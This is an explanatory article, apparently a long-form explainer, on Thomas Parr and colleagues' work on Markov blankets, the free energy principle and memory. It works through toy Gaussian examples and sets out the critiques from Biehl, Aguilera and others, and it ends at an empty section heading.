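# Thomas Parr on Markov blankets, memory and the free energy principle

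## What is a Markov blanket, and how did it become the boundary of an agent?

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates two other sets statistically, so that anyone who knows the blanket variables learns nothing more about one set by looking at the other. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in his 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, as an aid to reasoning with networks of probabilities. In the 2010s the neuroscientist Karl Friston of University College London and his collaborators began using it to describe the boundary between a living thing and its surroundings. Examples include a cell membrane, and the sense organs and muscles between a brain and the world. They also used it to recast the free energy principle, Friston's earlier idea about how brains work, as the claim that anything with a lasting boundary behaves as if it were inferring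 what lies outside.

Thomas Parr, one of these collaborators, is an Academic Clinical Fellow at the University of Oxford, where he applies theoretical neurobiology to neurological disease, according to the university's graduate school for clinical academics (OUCAGS, 2025). In *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics*, which went online in December 2019 and is usually cited as 2020, Parr, Da Costa and Friston derived a form of inference from the existence of a blanket. In *Memory and Markov Blankets* (2021), Parr, Da Costa, Conor Heins, Maxwell Ramstead and Friston asked how something behind a blanket can remember.

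### Pearl's definition

Two thermometers hang in the same garden. Their readings rise and fall together, so one reading is informative about the other. To someone who already knows the true air temperature, however, the second reading adds nothing about the first, because all that remains in each is the instrument's own error. The readings are conditionally independent given the temperature. With μ for the internal variables, η for the external ones and b for the blanket, the condition is

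p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b).

Pearl worked with Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each variable is a node and an arrow runs from one node (the parent) to another that depends on it directly (the child). A node's Markov blanket consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with seven nodes. Node 5 has parents 2 and 3 and children 6 and 7, and node 4 shares a child with it. If we know the values of these five nodes, learning the value of node 1 gives us no more information about node 5.

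Knowledge of a child links its parents, and the blanket has to contain the other parents to cut that link. For example, a car that will not start may have a flat battery or an empty tank. The two faults are unrelated, but once the driver knows that the car will not start, learning that the tank is full makes a flat battery more likely.

In this original setting, a Markov blanket is a feature of a model. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues describe it as a formal property of nodes in a network. They describe such networks as useful abstractions of complicated phenomena.

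### Three variables worked out

The memory paper contains an example small enough to check by hand. Each of the three parts is a single number, and together they follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero. The authors specify the distribution by its precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix. With the variables in the order internal, blanket, external, and with the parameter κ that controls their spread set to 1, its rows are

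(2, 1, 0)
(1, 2, 1)
(0, 1, 2).

The zeros in the corners make b a blanket. Apart from a constant, the negative logarithm of the probability of a state is μ² + b² + η² + μb + bη, and no term contains both μ and η. Once b is fixed, the sum splits into a part that depends only on μ and a part that depends only on η. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the probability factorises as the definition requires.

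Inverting the matrix gives the covariances:

(3/4, −1/2, 1/4)
(−1/2, 1, −1/2)
(1/4, −1/2, 3/4).

The corner entry is now 1/4, so inside and outside vary together, with a correlation of 1/4 divided by 3/4, or 1/3. Subtracting the part of their covariance that runs through the blanket gives the covariance that remains once b is known: 1/4 − (−1/2)(−1/2)/1 = 0.

In the same example, an observer who sees only that η = 1 should expect μ to be 1/3, and the variance of that forecast falls from 3/4 to 2/3. An observer who sees that b = 1 should expect μ to be −1/2, with a variance of 1/2, and learning η as well changes neither figure. The two sides of a blanket can therefore have a good deal of correlation, as long as they are independent once b is known.

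### Random motion, surprise and free energy

The example so far is static, but living things move, and partly at random. Physicists describe such motion with an equation in which the rate of change of a state x is the sum of a regular push f(x), which depends on the current state, and a random jolt ω. For example, if someone keeps shaking a bowl with a marble in it, the slope pushes the marble towards the bottom and the shaking scatters it. Nobody can say where the marble will be in an hour, but the odds of finding it at each place settle into a fixed pattern, called the steady-state density. If someone flicks the marble up the side, the odds return to that pattern.

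The Gaussian above is the steady-state density of a moving system of this kind. Parr and colleagues started 512 simulated copies at the same point and ran them for 16 units of time. At the end, the internal and external values had correlations of −0.53 and −0.55 with the blanket and 0.37 with each other, close to the exact values of −0.58, −0.58 and 0.33. The internal and external values are independent given the blanket at steady state, but they can depend on each other before the system gets there. In the 2021 paper, this dependence is what allows for memory.

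Given a steady-state density, every state has a surprise, which here means the negative natural logarithm of its probability rather than a feeling. In the three-variable system, the state (1, 1, 1) has 5 nats more surprise than the centre (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). The state (1, −1, 1) has only 1 nat more, because the blanket there has the opposite sign to its neighbours, as it usually does. Ramstead, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2019), in *Multiscale integration*, explain surprise as a measure of how uncharacteristic a sensory state is for the system. Averaged over a long time, surprise equals entropy, a measure of how widely a system's states are dispersed, if the system spends time in each state in proportion to its probability. An organism that keeps its average surprise low therefore stays within a limited range of states.

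Variational free energy comes from physics, where Richard Feynman used it to solve difficult integrals in quantum theory. Statisticians later adopted it to approximate inferences that are too laborious to do exactly. Bruineberg and colleagues introduce the problem with a shopper who knocks on a watermelon to find out if it is ripe. Suppose that 60 per cent of melons are ripe, and that a ripe one sounds hollow with probability 0.8 and an unripe one with probability 0.3. A hollow sound then has probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, so its surprise is 0.51 nats. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a hollow-sounding melon is ripe, called the exact posterior, is 0.48/0.6 = 0.8.

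Now suppose that the shopper simply believes the odds to be even. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far this belief q lies from the posterior p: it is the average, under q, of the logarithm of q/p. Here it comes to 0.22 nats. It is zero only when the two distributions coincide, and it is not a distance in the ordinary sense, since from p to q it would be 0.19. Variational free energy is the surprise of the observation plus this divergence:

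F = surprise + KL divergence = 0.51 + 0.22 = 0.73 nats.

Because the divergence is never negative, F is never smaller than the surprise. As the shopper's belief that the melon is ripe rises from 0.5 to 0.8, F falls to 0.51 and stops there.

The calculation is useful when there are many hidden variables, though it seems roundabout for one melon. Finding the probability of an observation then requires a sum over every way it could have come about, which is often infeasible to compute. Free energy can also be written without that sum, as the average under q of ln q(x) − ln p(x, y), where x is the hidden cause and y the observation. Anyone who can evaluate this expression can improve a belief by lowering F step by step, without computing the posterior.

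A system can lower F by revising its belief, which narrows the gap to the posterior, or by acting to bring about less surprising observations. Kirchhoff and colleagues identify these with perception and action, which together are called active inference. The free energy principle is the claim that systems which persist behind a Markov blanket behave as if they did both. In *Five Fristonian Formulae*, Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues (2025) present the principle as a mathematical statement about systems that interact across a boundary, and extend it from organelles and cells to organisms and societies.

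### From statistics to the edge of a thing

In earlier versions of the free energy principle, the Markov blanket did not define the boundary of an agent. Friston had argued that systems which fail to minimise free energy cannot last, because their sensory states would disperse without limit. In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) conceded that this was somewhat tautological and reversed the argument, claiming that any system that exists will appear to minimise free energy. He then needed a criterion for when a system exists separately from its surroundings, so he adopted the Markov blanket from Pearl.

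Friston's reasoning starts from physics. Many forces act only over short distances, so things that are far apart cannot influence each other directly, and whatever lies between them forms a blanket. The surface of a cell is one example. He argued that a candle flame has no blanket, because the flow of gas destroys any pattern of interaction among its molecules almost at once. He also divided the blanket into sensory states, which internal states do not directly influence, and active states, which external states do not directly influence. In a cell, he assigned the surface of the membrane to the sensory states and the protein filaments beneath it to the active states. Influence can then run in a circle, from the outside through sensory states to the inside and back out through active states.

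Friston simulated what he called a primordial soup to show that such structure arises on its own. The soup held 128 subsystems, comparable to large molecules. Each had a position, a velocity and three "electrochemical" values that followed the Lorenz equations, a standard way to generate irregular motion. Subsystems less than one unit apart affected each other's chemistry. They repelled each other strongly at close range and attracted each other weakly when their chemical states agreed. Friction and a pull towards the centre held the soup together. Friston prevented a randomly chosen third of the subsystems from affecting the chemistry of the rest.

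After 2,048 simulated seconds he listed which subsystems had come within range of each other during the last 256. This list is the adjacency matrix A, a table of who influences whom. From it he computed

B = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA,

where Aᵀ is A with rows and columns exchanged. The three terms pick out children, parents and parents of children, so B is Pearl's rule in matrix form. The leading eigenvector of B gives each subsystem a score for how firmly it belongs to the most densely connected cluster. Friston took the eight highest scorers as internal, read their blanket off B, and counted everything else as external. Eight was his choice, and the formula returns a blanket for any set one starts from.

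The eight lay close together with the blanket around them. Friston then tested whether they carried information about the outside by using the chemistry of the internal subsystems to predict the movements of 82 external ones. As a control he reversed the external record in time, which destroys any real link. Five of the 82 scored higher than the best control, which had a probability of about 0.0005 of happening by chance, and the best-predicted subsystem was the farthest from the interior. He also did the equivalent of brain lesions by stopping the internal, the sensory or the active subsystems from affecting their neighbours' chemistry. Each time, the structure broke up within 512 seconds, while the intact soup kept its shape.

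Friston saw that a system can have many blankets. An animal's blanket encloses those of its organs, which enclose those of cells. He conjectured that living things have the blankets with the lowest entropy, but added that this could not be a full explanation, since a petrified stone has low entropy too. In *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics* (2019), he applied the idea beyond biology, arguing that anything that exists must have internal states that are statistically separable from what is external to it.

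In his 2013 paper, Friston already described sensory and active states as an agent's sensations and actions. Kirchhoff and colleagues apply the word "agent" more broadly. They argue that if the states behind a blanket behave as though they were optimising something, any system with a blanket can be thought of as a rudimentary "agent" that gathers evidence for its own existence. One of their examples is a pair of pendulums hanging from a movable beam. The beam is the blanket because, given its motion, the pendulums' swings are independent of each other. If the beam didn't move, the pendulums would never fall into step. Each pendulum "infers" the other in the sense that its state carries information about the other's.

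Kirchhoff and colleagues call this mere active inference. They do not regard the pendulums as autonomous, because they think autonomy requires adaptive active inference, in which a system models the consequences of its possible actions and chooses among those actions. An animal that cannot swim and keeps away from a riverbank qualifies, because it avoids an outcome it has not yet experienced. Kirchhoff and colleagues also find blankets within blankets in organisms, from the parts of a cell up to the whole animal and out into its local environment, so the boundary of a living system need not be its skin.

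Ramstead and colleagues applied the idea to a dispute in the philosophy of mind over whether cognition is confined to the brain or extends to the body and the tools and customs around it. They argued that a cognitive system has as many boundaries as it has subsystems with blankets, rather than one right boundary, and that which of them matters depends on the phenomenon and on what the researcher wants to explain. Still, they wrote that their claims about the boundaries of cognitive systems "are ontological", meaning that they are about what exists and not just about what is convenient to describe. On their account, the blankets result from a system's own dynamics, and in that sense biological systems "carve out their own boundaries".

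## What does the 2020 paper derive from a Markov blanket?

Parr and colleagues first use the blanket to treat internal states as beliefs about external states. They then add motion and argue that these beliefs improve as they would under statistical inference. Finally, they calculate the heat that this improvement gives off. Each step needs assumptions beyond the blanket, and most later criticism concerns those assumptions.

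### Internal states as beliefs

Each blanket state b has a most likely internal state and a most likely external state. In vision, for example, the blanket includes the activity of the retina and the angle of the eye. For each combination of the two, there is a most likely pattern of activity in the visual cortex and a most likely position for the object in view. Parr and colleagues assume that the distributions of internal and external states given b each have a single peak.

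Every blanket state thus pairs an internal state μ(b) with an external state η(b). The function that leads from one to the other is the synchronisation map σ:

η(b) = σ(μ(b)).

In the three-variable Gaussian example, μ(b) and η(b) both equal −b/2, so σ returns its input unchanged. For instance, when the blanket state is 2, μ(b) and η(b) are both −1.

Such a map does not always exist. Suppose a creature's interior responds only to light, while the danger outside correlates only with smell. Two blanket states with the same light but different smells then correspond to the same internal state but different external states, so no function can map that internal state to both external states. Parr and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that each blanket state has its own most likely internal state, which is sufficient but stricter than necessary. In *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*,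 Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021) proved that the map exists for Gaussian systems exactly when any two blanket states that share an expected internal state also share an expected external state. If the couplings are random, this condition holds with probability 1 when the blanket has no more dimensions than the interior, but may fail when it has more.

Parr and colleagues use the Laplace assumption to give a belief a spread as well as a best guess. The assumption treats the distribution of external states near its peak as Gaussian. Each most likely internal state then represents a Gaussian belief with mean σ(μ) and a variance that depends on how sharply surprise rises around the peak. At b = 2 in the example, the belief has mean −1 and variance 1/2. It equals the exact posterior because the system is itself Gaussian.

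Internal states now have two geometries. One describes how the probabilities of the internal states themselves change, and the other describes the distance between the beliefs they stand for. The KL divergence is not a true distance, but it is approximately symmetric for very small changes of belief. Its curvature at the point where the two beliefs coincide gives the Fisher information metric, and adding up small steps measured with this metric gives a length. For Gaussian beliefs with a fixed variance, the length is the shift in the mean divided by the standard deviation. In the example, moving the internal state by 1 moves the belief by 1/0.71, or about 1.41.

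### Descent on free energy

The second move adds the equation for random motion, with its regular push f(x) and random jolts. Parr and colleagues assume that the jolts are Gaussian, very brief and independent of each other, and that the system has a steady state. The push must then have the form

f(x) = (Q − Γ)∇ℑ(x),

where ℑ is surprise, ∇ℑ is its slope and Γ is half the variance of the jolts. The part with Γ is the dissipative flow, which runs downhill towards likelier states. Larger jolts require a faster descent, or the system would disperse. The part with Q is the solenoidal flow, which circles among equally likely states, like a marble that rolls round the side of a bowl without getting any lower.

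Parr and colleagues assume that Q is block-diagonal "to keep things simple", so solenoidal flow can link variables within a group, such as the internal or external variables, but not variables in different groups.

They then use the synchronisation map to translate the motion of the most likely external state into motion of the most likely internal state, and to translate the slope of surprise in the same way. The result is

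rate of change of μ(b) = −Γσ ∇F(μ, b),

where Γσ is Γ rescaled by the slope of σ, and F is variational free energy. Free energy can replace the joint surprise of external and blanket states here because, under the Laplace assumption, the two differ only by a constant. Active states follow a similar equation, since external states do not influence them directly.

At b = 2 in the example, the blanket has a surprise of 2.92 nats. With an internal state of −1, the belief matches the posterior, so F is also 2.92. With an internal state of 0, the belief is 1 nat from the posterior, so F rises to 3.92. If there is no solenoidal flow, the push on the internal state is −Γ(2μ + b), which is −Γ times the slope of F and drives the state back towards −1. Action can lower F by reducing the surprise. Moving the blanket from 2 to 1 would reduce it by 1.5 nats. Parr and colleagues compare this to homeostasis,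 in which the body corrects departures from its normal ranges.

### Heat, risk and ambiguity

The third move concerns whole paths. A path that leads towards likelier states is more probable than the same path run backwards, and the logarithm of the ratio is proportional to the heat given off along the way. Leaving out solenoidal flow, Parr and colleagues obtain

heat = −kT × (change in surprise) ≈ −kT × (change in F),

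where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. They apply this to the path of the expected external state, which is the mean of the belief. In the example, a return of the internal state from 0 to −1 at a fixed blanket state removes 1 nat. At body temperature (310 kelvin) this dissipates about 4.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and the path is about 2.7 times as probable as its reverse.

The approximation holds near the peak, where the curvature of surprise hardly changes. The conversion to joules also requires the random fluctuations to be thermal, because Parr and colleagues set the strength of the fluctuations, Γ, equal to kT. Neural firing rates, for instance, may fluctuate for other reasons. Variational free energy by itself is measured in nats, and *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) notes that, despite its name, it "is not a physical free energy".

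Time reversal is one way to compare a path's probability under two kinds of dynamics. Results of this general type are called fluctuation theorems. Parr and colleagues derive another by comparing the system's ordinary dynamics with its dynamics given the current average internal state. This yields an upper bound on how surprising the future internal and blanket states will be on average. The bound is the expected free energy:

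G = risk + ambiguity.

Risk is the KL divergence between the predicted path of the external states and their paths at steady state. Ambiguity is the average uncertainty about internal and blanket states that remains once the external states are known. In the example, the steady-state density of the external state at a single moment has mean 0 and variance 3/4. A prediction with mean −1 and variance 1/2 therefore has a risk of 0.70 nats, while one with mean 0 and the same variance has a risk of only 0.04 nats. The ambiguity is the same in both cases.

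Decision theorists and neuroscientists already used risk and ambiguity to describe choice, so Parr and colleagues see a link to planning. To make this link, they have to assume a creature whose model includes its own future actions. Such a creature would behave like a "'crooked' scientist", who looks for informative data but favours data that agree with prior beliefs. A system as simple as the three-variable one has no such model.

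### Counterexamples and a reply

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, went through Friston's 2013 argument step by step. They pointed out that researchers had used "Markov blanket" for two different conditions, neither of which implies the other. The first is that internal and external states do not directly influence each other, internal states do not directly influence sensory states, and external states do not directly influence active states. The second is that, at steady state, internal and external states are independent given the sensory and active states. Biehl and colleagues constructed a linear system of four variables that meets the first condition, but its internal and external states have a correlation of 0.15 given the sensory and active states.

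They also found systems for which the central claim of 2013 fails, because no belief that depends only on the internal state makes the motion a descent on free energy. Where such a belief exists, it can be arbitrarily far from the exact posterior. Friston had reasoned that the KL divergence between the two must be zero because its slope is zero, but a slope of zero everywhere only shows that the divergence is constant, and it can be a large constant.

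Two of Biehl and colleagues' points apply to the 2020 paper. With a block-diagonal Q, influence between two groups of states is either mutual or absent. Internal states do not directly influence sensory states, so sensory states cannot directly influence internal states. For the same reason, active states cannot directly influence external states. The four groups form a chain from external to sensory to active to internal, and Biehl and colleagues question whether the names "sensory" and "active" still fit.

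Biehl and colleagues also doubt that the interior, rather than the blanket, encodes the belief. In the 2020 paper, the belief depends on the most likely internal state given the blanket, so the blanket alone determines it. In the example, anyone who knows that b = 2 can work out the belief without knowing the actual internal state. That state varies around −1 with a variance of 1/2, and the belief it would encode differs from the posterior by half a nat on average. Biehl and colleagues accept that their technical counterexamples don't apply to the newer argument.

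In their reply, *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) concede that the early papers did not state that the principle applies only where the rule about influence and the conditional independence both hold. They also relax the assumption about Q. Solenoidal flow may now link external with sensory states, and internal with active states, as in the neural circuits that generate the rhythm of breathing. This lets sensory states influence internal states directly again. They expect the chain to remain common where forces are short-range, as in a simple cell.

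The 2020 paper argues that the size of the gap between belief and posterior does not matter as long as it is constant, since a constant leaves the slope of free energy unchanged. It concedes that nothing guarantees a constant gap. It also states that the inference "emerges only in expectation", and compares this to how neuroscientists average many recordings to find the brain's typical response to a stimulus.

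### How often do the conditions hold?

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, tested the derivation on linear systems with weak couplings, the simplest kind that could satisfy it. They assumed the rule about direct influence and calculated the precision matrix as a series in the coupling strength. The internal and external states are independent given the blanket at first order, but generally not at second order, because sensory states can influence both sides at once, and so can active states. The dependence disappears only if the terms happen to cancel or the couplings have a special layout, such as a one-way ring. Even the ring generally has no blanket when the couplings are stronger.

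The block-diagonal assumption fails even at first order. Satisfying it requires removing the influence of active states on external states and of sensory states on internal states, the links that carry action and perception. All remaining couplings between groups must be symmetric, which Aguilera and colleagues consider highly unusual for living systems. They doubt that the relaxed version in the reply helps, because they do not see how to connect it to the minimisation of free energy. The synchronisation map, by contrast, exists in many linear systems. It does not need a Markov blanket, because any set of variables with suitable correlations to both sides can provide the map.

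Their other main objection is that the 2020 paper treats the average rate of change of external states as if it were the rate of change of the average external state. At b = 2 in the example, without solenoidal flow, external states above −1 tend to fall and those below it tend to rise, so their average rate of change is zero. But the average external state, which is also the most likely one, is −b/2, so it moves whenever the blanket moves. If b drops to 1, it goes from −1 to −1/2. When Aguilera and colleagues simulated both, a variable that followed the average rate of change drifted away like a random walk, even with very little noise, while the true most likely state did not.

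A weaker claim would be that only the average push descends free energy. Aguilera and colleagues reply that one can infer little from this about what a system does, since its next step also depends on where it has been. They describe a two-variable system that spirals in towards its centre while the average push for a given blanket state points outwards. They compare the weaker claim to the statement that a population of organisms maximises fitness on average, from which one cannot predict how any one organism will behave.

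Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, agree that the two rates differ and trace the confusion to an "unfortunate notational choice" in the 2020 paper. One equation shows the rate of change of the most likely external state where it should show an average rate. They hold that the principle never needed the stronger reading. But the correction creates a problem for the 2020 paper's derivation, which uses the synchronisation map to relate rates of change across the blanket. As Aguilera and colleagues had pointed out, that step is valid for the most likely states but not for average rates. Average rates need a different map, which Aguilera's group could derive for linear systems but which may not exist in general.

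Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, report "general agreement" with the critics on how common blankets are. They derive the exact condition for a blanket to exist in Gaussian steady states under the relaxed form of Q. The solenoidal coupling between external and sensory states, multiplied by the statistical dependence between sensory and internal states, must be zero. They expect this to happen often in large systems where each part interacts with few others, because the product of two long lists of mostly zeros is usually zero. But this assumes that most pairs of variables are already independent given the rest, which is close to what the argument is meant to establish.

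In his doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), Da Costa recalls finding as a student that the free energy principle still lacked rigorous mathematical foundations. The 2021 paper he wrote with Friston and others is better supported than the 2020 one because it claims less. Da Costa and colleagues assume a Gaussian steady state with a blanket and a synchronisation map. They prove that, for every blanket state, the expected internal state is the one that minimises free energy. (Their free energy includes the surprise of the internal state, so moving that state by 1 in the example raises free energy by 2 nats.) They do not claim that free energy always falls on the way to steady state, and they note that even its average can rise for a while when solenoidal flow dominates.

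They also show that internal and external states can influence each other directly and still have the same precision matrix as in the three-variable example, including its zeros. A Markov blanket in the statistical sense therefore need not prevent direct influence between them.

Other defenders would change what the blanket applies to. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, accepts that the version based on states is unsuitable for some simple systems and conjectures that one based on paths would restore the principle's scope. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) takes this approach, defining the blanket for whole histories, and acknowledges that such systems do not generally have a blanket in their steady-state density. That may be a better foundation, but it does not repair the 2020 derivation, which depends on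 the steady-state density throughout. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray--Scott Spots?* (2026) lists the steady state, the blanket and the synchronisation map as separate requirements. For the chemical system simulated in that study, the steady-state requirement alone concerns a density over about two million variables.

### What "as if it infers" asserts

For a Gaussian system that meets these requirements, "as if it infers" means that, at each blanket state, the average internal state is the one whose associated belief matches the posterior. This result is a theorem, so an experiment could only test whether a particular system meets the requirements. The phrase does not mean that the system calculates free energy, or that its internal state at a given moment is a good guess about the outside. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel add that the principle leaves open whether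 a system really descends free energy or can merely be described that way.

According to *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), anyone who interprets a system as inferring something must first choose a map from its states to beliefs. Most systems allow many such maps, and the choice "belongs to the observer and not to the system itself". For their description, Parr and colleagues chose the synchronisation map together with a Gaussian spread.

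The paper's derivation does not determine which side of the blanket is the agent. In the three-variable example, the precision matrix stays the same if the internal and external variables trade places, so the outside "infers" the inside as accurately as the inside infers the outside. Parr and colleagues accept this kind of reversal when they discuss populations, where the individuals who infer from one point of view are inferred from another.

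## How can a system with a Markov blanket remember?

A person who looks around a room and then closes their eyes still knows where the chair is, even though light from it no longer reaches the retina. In *Memory and Markov Blankets*, Parr and colleagues ask how a creature with a Markov blanket could do this. If the brain and the room are independent given the present state of the sense organs, closing the eyes should erase everything the brain holds about the room. Neurons also often keep firing faster after a stimulus disappears and before the animal responds to it.

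### Having a steady state without being at it

According to Parr and his co-authors, a system always has a steady-state density but is never at it. The blanket condition describes this density, which gives the odds for someone who knows nothing about the system's recent past. An observation changes those odds. Someone who has just seen the marble near the rim of the bowl should expect it to be there a moment later, and the sighting becomes useless only after enough shaking.

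Observing the blanket in state b₀ sets new initial conditions. With τ for the time since then,

p(μ, b, η) = lim (τ→∞) p(μ, b, η, τ | b₀).

The steady-state density on the left factorises, but at any finite time the density on the right need not, because internal and external states may both still depend on b₀. This shared past can make them dependent even given the present blanket state, and Parr and colleagues identify this temporary dependence with memory. They also insist that the system must forget, since it would soon be unrecognisable if every disturbance changed it permanently.

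### How the dependence arises and fades

Parr and his co-authors demonstrate this with the three-variable Gaussian system. They simulated 512 copies starting at (1, 1, 1), whose averages swung back and forth around zero and gradually settled. They then calculated how the distribution itself evolves, which is equivalent to simulating an unlimited number of copies. The internal–external entry of the precision matrix moved away from zero and later returned to it.

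In further simulations they began with the steady-state density but raised the blanket's precision from 2 to e⁴, or about 55, as if someone had just observed the blanket at its expected value of zero. With Φ for the precision matrix and κ = 1, the internal–external entry Φμη changes at the rate

γ(1 − ½Φμμ − ½Φηη)Φμη + ¼(Φbμ + Φbη − 2ΦbμΦbη) + θ[2(Φbμ − Φbη) + Φμμ − Φηη].

γ scales both the random jolts to the internal and external variables and the dissipative flow that counteracts them, while θ scales the solenoidal flow. All three terms are zero at the start, because Φμη is zero and the blanket has the same link (an entry of 1) to each side. But solenoidal flow immediately pushes the two links in opposite directions, so the last term becomes nonzero and moves Φμη away from zero. Near the steady state, the first term is roughly −γΦμη, which pulls Φμη back toward zero.

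A more intuitive explanation is that the internal variable in this system pushes the blanket up and the external variable pushes it down. If the blanket was at zero a moment ago and has since risen, either a high internal value or a low external value could be responsible. Learning that the external value is high makes a high internal value more likely, just as a full tank made a flat battery more likely in the car that would not start. This reasoning requires knowing where the blanket started, because otherwise we can't tell that it has risen.

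The effect is moderate. If the observation of the blanket is exact, then a quarter of a time unit later the internal and external variables have a correlation of 0.36 given the present blanket. The correlation falls to zero at about 0.64 units, reaches −0.26 at 1 unit, and then fades.

### Measuring how long a memory lasts

Parr and colleagues propose four measures of memory. The first is the precision entry. The second is the conditional mutual information between inside and outside given the blanket, which in the case just described is 0.07 nats after a quarter of a unit and 0.04 after 1 unit. The third is information length, the distance a distribution travels on its way back to steady state, measured with the same Fisher metric as in the 2020 paper. They subtract from this the length travelled by the blanket's own distribution. The fourth is the set of decay times of the covariance matrix,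 the time each component of a disturbance takes to shrink to 1/e of its size. Decay times are the least specific measure, because they do not separate dependence that runs through the blanket from dependence that does not.

The authors varied each of γ, θ and κ from 1/4 to 2 while holding the other two at 1. With all three at 1, the longest decay time is 2.0 units. The table gives the values at the ends of each range, calculated from the paper's equations.

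| Parameter | What it scales | Longest decay time at 1/4 | Longest decay time at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ | jolts and dissipative flow, inside and outside | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| θ | solenoidal flow | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| κ | steady-state variance, inside and outside | 0.5 | 4.0 |

The longest decay time is close to 2κ/γ, so a system forgets slowly if its jolts are weak or its steady state is broad. Noise shrinks the later peaks of dependence but does not change when they occur.

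Solenoidal flow affects the timing instead. With a larger θ, the distribution takes a longer route back to steady state but travels proportionally faster, so the memory lasts no longer. With a smaller θ, each period of dependence lasts longer but arrives later, when dissipation has weakened it. Parr and his co-authors see a trade-off between how long a memory persists and how much information it carries.

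They compare κ to the breadth of a prior belief. If the steady state is narrow, the system returns to it vigorously after a deviation, and mutual information peaks high and early but soon disappears. A broad steady state lets both the deviation and the dependence last longer.

Parr and his co-authors interpret the repeated peaks as a kind of echo. A sensation changes internal states, which cause actions, and these actions bring external states back into synchrony with internal states for a while.

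They repeated the exercise with variables that each take one of three values, so probability flows among 27 combinations. Fixing the blanket again produced a temporary dependence, and faster dissipation again shortened it. Changing θ made little difference. The comparison with the Gaussian case is loose, because scaling the two flows independently can produce negative probabilities in the categorical case.

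### Working memory and long-term memory

Parr and colleagues apply the idea to a standard test of working memory. An experimenter shows a cue, removes it, and after a delay asks for a response based on it. They treat the correct response as the external state, the cue and the behaviour as blanket states, and the neural activity behind the behaviour as the internal state. Accurate performance requires the internal and external states to remain dependent on each other throughout the delay.

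On their account, long-term memory differs mainly in how long it takes to decay. Neural populations change over microseconds to hundreds of milliseconds, and synapses over minutes to hours. Averages over many neurons or synapses also fluctuate less than individual neurons or synapses do, which corresponds to a smaller γ. They hold that all memory in cognitive systems involves temporary deviations from a Markov blanket, some of which last for years.

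Parr and his co-authors describe the simulations as simple proofs of principle. The Gaussian equations are linear, so they may be a poor guide to a nonlinear system far from its resting point. Each part is a single variable, so the internal states can't be separated into fast and slow ones, and the blanket can't be divided into sensory and active states. They also accept that the theory can do little to classify types of memory until someone specifies the internal, external and blanket states.

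### Is this memory in the ordinary sense?

In *Embracing sensorimotor history*, Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022) accept that inside and outside can be dependent while a system returns to steady state, but they object to requiring independence at steady state. In their example, a friend hands you a phone number on a piece of paper, and you memorise it and put the paper in a box. The number is then in your head and in the box, but not in your present sensations or movements. This can't happen with a steady-state blanket, because whatever inside and outside share must also be in the blanket. The three-variable system satisfies this rule. Its internal and external variables share 0.06 nats, less than the 0.20 that each shares with the blanket.

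Virgo and his co-authors rarely see any reason to expect such independence in an organism, and often see reason to expect the opposite. Aguilera and Buckley (2022) similarly call Markov blankets "highly unusual" in living systems, where influence runs in loops and pervasively couples organism and environment.

The two positions are compatible, as the law of total covariance shows. For a present blanket state b and a past one b₀,

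Cov(μ, η | b) = E[Cov(μ, η | b, b₀) | b] + Cov(E[μ | b, b₀], E[η | b, b₀] | b).

If the blanket holds at steady state, the left side is zero, so the two terms on the right must cancel. The first term is the average dependence that remains once the past blanket state is known, which is what the 2021 simulations measure. The second describes how the expected internal and external states vary together across the possible pasts. In the Gaussian example, the terms are +0.116 and −0.116 a quarter of a time unit after the observation.

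At a random moment, then, knowing the internal state adds no information about the present external state beyond what the blanket state provides. The dependence in the simulations appears only if one also knows an earlier blanket state. Parr and colleagues can hardly ignore random moments, since they introduce steady states by describing what one finds when sampling a living system at random times.

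Ordinary memory has the opposite pattern. Suppose that the cue in the working-memory test is left or right with equal probability, that the screen is blank only during the delay, and that the animal always remembers correctly. Someone who knows only that the screen is blank can learn the correct response from the animal's neural state, gaining ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information. Someone who also knows the cue learns nothing more from the neural state. Inside and outside are therefore dependent given the present blanket but independent given its past. A steady-state blanket could hold here only if the animal's neural state during a randomly chosen delay matched the correct response no more often than chance.

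The 2021 paper offers a partial reply, that if we forecast the next trial, the present cue is irrelevant and the blanket is restored. The present cue is indeed irrelevant by then, but the animal's neural state on the next trial will still match the correct response on that trial, so the blanket condition fails there too.

A system with a steady-state blanket can still have some memory. In the Gaussian example, the internal variable has a correlation of −0.72 with the blanket's value a quarter of a unit earlier, even given the blanket's present value. Internal states can therefore retain past sensations and information about how the outside used to be. But they can't carry any information about how the outside is now beyond what the present blanket provides. This limit also applies to the chair, because if nobody has moved it, remembering where it was would provide information about where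 it is now.

Parr and colleagues are right that a steady-state blanket is compatible with a temporary dependence. But a person's ability to find the chair with their eyes closed does not come from that dependence.

### Blankets that include the past

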